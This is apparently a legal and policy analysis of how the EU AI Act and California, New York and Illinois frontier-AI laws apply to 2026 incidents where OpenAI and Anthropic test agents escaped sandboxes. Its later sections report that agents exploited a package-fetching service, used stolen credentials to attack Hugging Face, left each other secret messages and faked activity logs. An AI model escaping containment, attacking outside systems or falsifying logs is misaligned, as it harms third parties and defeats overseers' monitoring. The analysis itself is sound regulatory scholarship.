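The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview showed how little the Commission could do before August. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that her talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once it had its enforcement powers.

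George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's dealings with governments, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. LaCasse's article describes an offer and continuing talks, although its headline says OpenAI granted the access. The Commission had not yet decided which of its bodies would use the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

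Anthropic later offered Mythos to ENISA. That agency helps Europe defend its networks but does not enforce the AI Act, so the offer did not solve the AI Office's access problem. The Next Web reported at the end of July that the office and its outside evaluators were still having trouble getting access to frontier models, including Mythos.

On 7 July the Commission presented its action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The plan proposed no new legislation, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) notes, and relied on the AI Act and the EU's existing cybersecurity laws. It includes an evaluation capacity, due in 2027, which is meant to give the AI Office independent assessments of advanced models before or as they reach the EU market. The Commission and ENISA will also write a "blueprint" for which European organisations should get access to models with strong hacking skills, and on what terms.

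Other parts of the plan are meant to help defenders. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* promises a secure platform by the end of 2026 for testing how hospitals, banks and energy companies could safely use such models, and a campaign to help maintainers of open-source software fix their most critical flaws. Virkkunen noted that a major vulnerability can cost over €1 million on the grey market, while an advanced model can produce an exploit in minutes or hours. These measures may be useful, but they add no obligations for developers. The plan also assumes that the danger begins when a model reaches the market, but within days OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test.

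### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the Act, which AGORA reproduces, exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Such activities must still comply with applicable EU law. Lawyers now argue about the article's last sentence, "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

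The argument for exempting the July incidents is that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts the testing of unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Unlike Article 2(8), the definition has no exception for testing in real-world conditions, so a lawyer who showed that Article 2(8) did not apply would still have to deal with the definition.

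Critics of that reading answer that Hugging Face's production systems are plainly part of the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. This is persuasive as policy, but Article 3(57) defines "testing in real-world conditions" more narrowly, as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A recital in the preamble, reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, describes a special regime for such tests of high-risk systems. This description fits a company trying out a medical device on real patients, but it is a poor fit for a hacking exercise that was supposed to stay in a sandbox, even if the exercise ends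 up on somebody else's servers.

The better argument for applying the Act starts from the word "development" in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Recital 114 adds that providers should take appropriate measures throughout a model's lifecycle, and both the recital and the Code provide for testing before release. Developers may also have to notify the Commission of a model months before they release it. If Article 2(8) excluded all activity before release from the Act, these provisions would have very little effect.

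The two sets of provisions can be reconciled by reading the duties as applying only to the provider of a model that goes on the market, but as also covering that model's development. A company would then break the law by releasing a model it had not tested for hacking, even though the failure to test came before release. It would have no duties under Article 55 for a model it never released. This reading would give most of the Act's wording a purpose, but it would not cover the sort of model that escaped in July.

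### The unreleased prototype

One of the two OpenAI models in the July attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. This model is the harder case for the Commission because the exemption, read plainly, covers it, and the duties could not extend back from a release that never happens.

The Commission has suggested two ways around this. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing the model on the market. Recital 97 partly supports this. It exempts a company's own model from the obligations only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are unaffected. So a developer that uses an unreleased model to write code for its commercial products might well be covered. It is much harder to argue that a prototype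 used only for hacking tests has been placed on the market, though in practice a developer may use the same model for both.

The other suggestion came from a Commission official, who told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. But the Act defines placing on the market as a first *supply* in the course of commercial activity, and nobody has supplied an escaped model to anyone, even if it has effects. The same article reports that experts think the Act does not apply to the incidents, and they are probably right for a prototype like this one.

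If OpenAI later turns the prototype into a product, however, it would need to show that it had assessed and mitigated the risks from the model's development. It would find it difficult to leave out an attack on another company during that time.

### The model already on sale

The other model in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol. MLex describes the models involved as unreleased, but The Next Web calls Sol OpenAI's flagship and says developers had ranked it on a public coding leaderboard. If Sol was on sale in the EU at the time, the exemption does not protect OpenAI's tests of it, whether or not they took place in real-world conditions, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model is placed on the market. The same applies to any of Anthropic's three Claude models that was on sale when it broke into an outside system.

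Under the Commission's guidelines for providers, OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that the version under test, with the usual safeguards switched off, was not the version on sale. The guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. If switching off safeguards created a new, unreleased model, a company could escape Article 55 whenever it ran the kind of test that the Code requires.

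Article 55 does not forbid incidents, so to prove a breach the Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had neglected the risk of a capable model escaping a hacking test, and that this risk was large enough to be systemic. There is some good evidence of neglect, as OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack had peaked. It is more doubtful that the risk was systemic if one looks only at the damage at Hugging Face, but the case is stronger if one considers what 700 cooperating agents could have done to a hospital network.

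A company could also object to a penalty for something it did before 2 August, because the duties applied in July but the power to fine did not. The Commission could still examine how the company has run its tests since 2 August.

### Questions, replies and possible investigations

Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report of 31 July carried by The Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true, since the Commission may not have passed on to Parliament what the companies told it in confidence.

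The first formal requests for information went out in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them on the 26th, while Mondaq dates them to the 29th. Most coverage gives a figure of more than 30 companies, which can mislead because Mondaq applies it only to the requests about copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the companies that received a separate set about safety and security. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the safety questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

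In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. According to Constantin, the AI Office had found the documents the companies handed over voluntarily insufficient and sent both formal requests. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

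Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to publish its interpretation of the exemption as soon as possible. The Commission says it will assess each incident case by case, which he told MLex was "not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, because companies are running hacking tests now and need to know which rules apply to them. Lagodinsky thinks the Act should be adequate for frontier models, but he wants it updated if the exemption turns out to cover models that break out and act by themselves. Scannell considers the Act already insufficient, particularly on cybersecurity.

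Others want the Commission to use its existing powers. In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter asking for the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those reports.

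Virkkunen says the Commission is ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources accepted that the Act exempts research but said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This sounds like a case under Article 55(1)(b), which would be much stronger for Sol than for the prototype. Officially, the Commission was still only assessing the companies' replies, as *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December. It had not found a breach, ordered any measure or fined anyone over the incidents.

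## What must developers do under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, so it was already in force when agents from OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, attacked Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although two of SB 315's main duties start a year later. All three laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a single incident involving a model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and it includes some cyberattacks.

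The laws follow a common template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and much of their wording is identical. Summaries tend to obscure the remaining differences. New York also replaced the entire text of its 2025 act before the act took effect, so older descriptions are unreliable. The authoritative texts are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as replaced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and California's SB 53, which AGORA reproduces.

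### Who has to comply

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to train one and intends to use that much. Later training counts too. Suppose that the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples trains it on 70 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 8.4 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 and the laws apply.

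A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A small laboratory that belongs to a big technology company therefore counts as large.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid every frontier developer from punishing certain whistleblowers. Only large developers have the more demanding duties. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) correctly separates large developers from smaller ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York law as one for large developers, omitting the smaller companies that must also report incidents.

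The penalties cover fewer developers than the duties do. In all three states, the fines for failing to publish a document or report an incident apply only to large developers. A startup with $400 million in revenue that concealed a critical safety incident would break all three laws but owe no fine under them. California's general law against illegal business practices might still apply.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A model offered through an online service with customers in New York presumably qualifies. The state exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

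### The framework and the duty to follow it

Each law centres on a frontier AI framework, which a large developer must publish on its website, review at least once a year and comply with. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company will apply, its use of outside testers and the security of unreleased weights. The others include how the company reviews its test results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and how it takes account of international standards.

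Developers, not the states, set the thresholds. Suppose a large developer's framework says it will restrict access to any model that can take over an undefended company network. If its tests show that a new model can do this, and it sells the model to everyone anyway, it has broken the law and the attorney general can sue. A competitor that set its threshold at taking over a well-defended, actively monitored network could sell an identical model without breaking its own framework.

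An attorney general could argue that an absurdly high threshold doesn't identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", as the laws require. That case would be hard to win in California, because SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so officials there would have a slightly stronger case.

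The attorney general can much more easily enforce a developer's framework if it makes specific promises than if it is written in generalities. A developer can also change its framework without any agency's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It could therefore relax a threshold just before a launch and explain why a few weeks later.

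Brookings describes California's approach as choosing transparency and disclosure over restrictions on capabilities. The clearest contrast with the EU is on testing, where the Code of Practice directs signatories to test for cyber offence and suggests how long testers should have. The state laws don't prescribe any test or minimum effort, so a developer must test a model for hacking before release only to the extent that its own framework requires.

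### Releasing a model and using it internally

When a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller developers need only give basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps they took under the framework. They can include this information in the "system card" that companies often publish with a model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format.

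Developers can publish the report when they release the model, and nobody in government has to read it first. They may remove trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April would probably count as deployment, because its partners received the model to find flaws in their own software. OpenAI's July test would not, because the company ran the models itself.

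The framework still has to cover such a test, because it must address catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. Here too, the developer decides what precautions to promise. SB 53 has no exemption for research before release, so it covers an unreleased prototype more clearly than the EU's AI Act does, provided the prototype was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

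Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, while New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to the change. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, and none of the laws gives officials a right to inspect the model instead.

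### Incidents and whistleblowers

California requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York counts the 72 hours from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because the law joins the two with "or", a developer might argue that it can wait for its own formal determination. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, which rules out that argument.

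For example, OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If all of these reporting rules had been in force and had covered the attack, the company would have had to report it by 23 July in New York and Illinois, by 25 July under the EU's Code and by 4 August in California.

Members of the public can report incidents, but employees are more likely to know about them. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a responsible manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the frontier AI law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report,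 and share reports with directors every quarter.

An engineer in another department who discovers a problem has to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

California's whistleblower protection is the strongest in court. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The Illinois act has no such rule of its own. Its provision on the internal reporting channel is almost word for word the same as California's, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists "enhanced" internal reporting among the features that distinguish Illinois.

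### Registration and audits

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the agency's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. It does not cover what the model can do, and neither law lets the agency refuse a company because its model is dangerous.

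The New York and Illinois laws impose a fine of $1,000 a day on anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a statement. Neither law defines that term, though a court would probably read it as a frontier model from a large developer. Illinois copied New York's law closely enough to repeat the drafting error.

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer if that is later, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but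 can require the auditor to read sensitive material at the developer's premises without taking notes.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. An auditor would have to report that a developer had skipped a hacking test it committed to in its framework. But because the audit checks compliance, the auditor has no duty to object that the framework includes too few tests. Incident reporting is in a separate section of the act, outside the audit's stated scope.

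Illinois's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) adds that many substantive duties begin in 2028, but the statute sets that later date only for the framework and the audit. Transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection have no later date, so they should apply from 2027. The framework's delay will matter little to a company that already has to publish one in California and New York.

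### Agencies and penalties

California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives the reports but has little power to make rules under SB 53. New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside its financial regulator and authorised it to write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency shares the work with the attorney general.

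| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework due | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
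| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main fines. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, and trivial for the biggest developers. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is a far greater threat, although a state could seek fines for several violations.

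A developer can also meet some of these duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. In California and New York, this option covers incident reporting. Illinois extends it to the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

### California's first year

When California passed SB 53, its legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. The law's main effect on those companies was to let the state penalize them for not following their own frameworks. As of early December 2026, California did not appear to have fined anyone for this.

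California decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute on its cover, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. These accusations resemble violations of SB 53, but an internal policy is not necessarily part of the published framework. SB 53 could still matter indirectly,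 because the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that are illegal under other laws.

Bonta's choice of older laws makes sense because SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, and he also wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and secure its test environments. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the fines he seeks are just $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Counting 80 such incidents as one violation each would bring the total to $200,000, though the court could count them differently.

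The suit also shows how little information SB 53 guarantees. Bonta had to issue subpoenas, and he complains that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted descriptions of selected incidents. According to *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

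Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned about this weakness a year earlier in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group argued that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, takes a more favourable view in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. The report says that SB 53 leaves risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and helps government bodies verify their claims. It adds that the resulting evidence should lead to better laws later. Singer and his colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they find that California must build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure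 it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The word "trust" in that description fits SB 53 better than "verify", because the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports but has no power to demand test data or examine a model. The Carnegie report may be more useful on the open practical choices, such as how detailed a framework must be, which companies the law should cover and which incident reports officials should deal with first. Some of its contributors and advisers have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services, so they now have a direct stake in those choices.

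By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. From the same date, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

### Preparations in New York

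New York has been setting up an office, DIGIT, before its RAISE Act takes effect. In September Governor Kathy Hochul announced that she had appointed Marc Gilman, DIGIT's first full-time employee, as deputy director for the act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT has since opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January. Official guidance now sets quarterly deadlines for the summaries of internal risk, the National Law Review reports. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

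New York is also trying to acquire the expertise that the Carnegie report recommends for California. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, The Paypers reports. The act itself only requires companies to publish their frameworks, but DIGIT can make them submit copies. The act does not expressly allow DIGIT to reject a framework that the centre finds too weak.

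The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A state with no frontier AI law of its own could then learn of an incident reported in New York.

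## Which cyberattacks do the state laws cover?

Nearly every duty in the three state laws depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition covers cyberattacks only if they are very large and a model carries them out without meaningful human supervision. If a criminal has a model break into banks and checks its work as it goes, the attack falls outside the definition regardless of how much the criminal steals.

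### The definition of catastrophic risk

California and New York word the definition identically, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act. Illinois based its act on the same template, so the same reading should apply there unless a difference in wording changes it. No court appears to have interpreted the definition yet, so the analysis below relies on the text.

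A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", which excludes dangers that nobody could have predicted or that are very remote. It must also come from a developer developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. These activities cover almost everything a developer does with a model, including internal tests.

The harm at stake must also arise from a single incident and involve either death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data or stolen trade secrets may count, but a fall in share prices does not. If an attack destroyed $300 million worth of data and alarmed investors, causing the victim's market value to fall by $5 billion, the damage under these laws would be $300 million.

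Neither law specifies whether lost sales count toward the $1 billion threshold. Cyberattacks often do most of their damage by halting a business, and a manufacturer that cannot take orders for a month loses income without obviously losing property. If courts exclude lost income, even some very costly attacks would fall below the threshold.

Finally, the incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

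- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The laws cover a cyberattack only if it meets the threshold for harm and involves the listed conduct. A California State Assembly summary gives only the threshold, describing catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so anyone relying on it would assume that every billion-dollar hack counts. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a guide by the law firm Skadden, includes the listed conduct and the condition about human oversight.

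Neither law defines "cyberattack". Ransomware surely counts, but scanning a network for weak points may not. A cyberattack does not have to be a crime to be covered, whereas the laws cover murder or theft only if a person who did the same thing would be guilty of it. This helps officials, who would not have to prove the intent that computer-crime law usually requires.

### When a person directs the model

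For weapons of mass destruction, the laws cover cases where the model only helps somebody. If a terrorist asks a model how to turn a virus into a weapon and it gives an expert-level answer, that is listed conduct, even if the terrorist makes every decision. If he instead uses the model to hack a city's water supply and supervises it closely, the clause on cyberattacks does not apply, even if the model is just as useful to him and just as many people die.

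California's legislature expressed concern in the opening findings of SB 53 about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gave AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Hacking and biological attacks are probably meant as the malicious uses, and loss of control as the malfunction. But findings impose no duties, much like the recitals of an EU law.

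SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a judge could use the finding to decide a doubtful case. Using the finding to cover a closely supervised attack would be much harder, because the judge would have to ignore the word "no" in "no meaningful human oversight". New York's version of the finding leaves out the examples, including hacking, so a judge there would have even less text to rely on.

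Doubtful cases will be common, since neither text explains what makes oversight "meaningful". The question came up indirectly at a California hearing on 10 August 2026, when John Lindsay of OpenAI testified that a capable AI system, once it has an objective, can automate an attack from end to end (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Suppose a criminal tells a model to get into a hospital's records and then leaves it unattended. He has chosen the target, but he doesn't supervise the model or intervene while it works. On the ordinary meaning of the words, this attack probably meets the condition.

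If that is right, the laws distinguish supervised attacks from unsupervised ones, regardless of whether a person ordered them. A developer could reply that giving the order is itself meaningful human involvement, and a court might agree.

A case from 2025 shows how hard it can be to judge whether people meaningfully supervised an attack. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model to spy on 30 organisations, including government agencies, and that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. That percentage alone doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show what the people did. Their supervision was probably meaningful if they chose targets and approved each break-in, but probably not if they only set up the software.

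Oddly, this condition means that the more closely a criminal supervises a model, the less these laws require of the company that built it. But as models get better at working alone, criminals will have less reason to supervise them, so more attacks may meet the condition even if the laws don't change.

A lawyer could also argue that the clause on evading control applies, because criminals often have to trick a model past its safeguards and a tricked model has escaped its developer's control. This argument is weak, because the person, not the model, has evaded the controls, and the model is still doing what its user wants.

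Companies guard against attacks that people direct. Guru testified that Anthropic tests each model's hacking ability before release and trains its models to refuse requests for ransomware attacks. State law doesn't clearly require either measure for attacks in which a person supervises the model. An attorney general could try to enforce such measures if a large developer includes them in its published framework. The developer might respond that the laws define a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and that promises about other attacks are therefore not part of it.

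### Four hypothetical attacks

The table applies the definition to four cases. In the first three, the damage is to property that the laws count.

| Case | Enough harm? | Listed conduct? | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal directs a model step by step through an attack that does $2 billion in damage | Yes | No | No |
| A model carries out the same attack unprompted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
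| A model attacks without supervision and does $200 million in damage | No | Yes | No |
| A model helps a company find flaws in its own software | No | No | No |

The state laws most clearly cover the unprompted $2 billion attack, provided that the risk of it was foreseeable. A developer might have argued in 2025 that nobody could expect a model to attack a stranger's systems without being told to, but that argument would be very weak after July 2026.

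The table simplifies the $200 million attack, because the definition covers risks as well as results. If a model does $200 million in damage by itself, its developer has good reason to think it could do $1 billion, and would have to address that larger risk under its framework. The amount of damage alone would not make the attack reportable. But if the attack shut down a hospital and one patient died, the developer might have to report it as a loss of control that caused a death.

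The limit to "a single incident" could also lead to disputes. If a model copied itself through ten companies in a weekend and did $200 million in damage at each, an attorney general would call this one incident costing $2 billion, and the developer would call it ten smaller ones. The laws have no rule for deciding which description is correct.

Guru gave two examples of flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found for defenders. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that its makers review with unusual care. The other was a 16-year-old bug in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run about five million times without catching it. Looking for flaws in one's own software is not a cyberattack, so this work is outside the definition. But a model that can find such flaws for a defender may also be able to exploit them unsupervised. The laws partly address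 this underlying skill by requiring a large developer's framework to describe its thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

### Public information and minor contributions

Both texts exclude risks from information that a model provides if people can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. For example, a model that explains a flaw described in a published security bulletin does not create a catastrophic risk under either text. Because the source must be something other than a foundation model, a developer cannot rely on the exclusion by arguing that a competitor's model would have given the same answer.

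This exclusion makes little difference to hacking. It covers only information, so it doesn't apply when a model uses a well-known technique to break into a network by itself. It also doesn't apply to a previously unknown flaw, which is the most valuable thing a frontier model can give an attacker. If a model only advises a person who then carries out the attack, the case already falls outside the definition because of the condition about human oversight. The exclusion matters more for weapons, where advice alone can be enough to meet the definition.

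The laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, the exclusion applies if a gang's ransomware works without AI and the gang uses a model only to translate the ransom note. It would not apply if the model had found the way into the victim's network. A developer can't escape the definition just by pointing out that the model worked through other software, as hacking agents nearly always do.

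Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include authorised hacking by an intelligence agency. New York's act adds that a large developer may still argue that someone else is responsible for the harm.

### Were the July break-ins reportable?

The duty to report applies only to a "critical safety incident", and the laws recognise four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
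- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider list, which includes thefts of weights that cause only property damage. That list helps determine which employees are protected but does not change what the company must report.

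OpenAI lost control of its agents in July. Their test environment had one connection to the outside, an internal service that fetched software from public libraries. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other means to enter Hugging Face, where they took more than 17,000 automated actions. But there are no reports of anyone being hurt, or of damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the attack could only have been reportable as deception.

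Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports, citing METR's investigation, that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like a deceptive technique for defeating a developer's monitoring.

SB 53 excludes safety evaluations only from its deception category, and only if they are designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, stating that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. It could argue that escaping from a sandbox is a form of hacking and that switching off the safeguards invited it. This argument is stronger for the escape than for the faked logs, which the test had not called for.

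The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is harder to establish. The agents' ability to work together in large numbers is evidence that it did, but they were trying to improve a test score, which is far from causing 50 casualties. One can reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the attack, though the condition is vague enough for a company to disagree in good faith.

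State officials took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither remark identifies which condition the attack failed to meet. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. If those logs made the incident reportable, California's 15-day reporting period would arguably have started when OpenAI discovered them.

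Anthropic's three incidents fit none of the four kinds, because nobody was injured and nothing suggests that the models deceived Anthropic. Guru testified that the models had used very basic techniques and had not affected customer data. Meta disclosed similar breakouts, and Constantin reports that these did not trigger SB 53 either. California requires companies to disclose data breaches when somebody hacks them, as KQED points out, but no comparable rule requires a developer to tell the public that its model hacked somebody.

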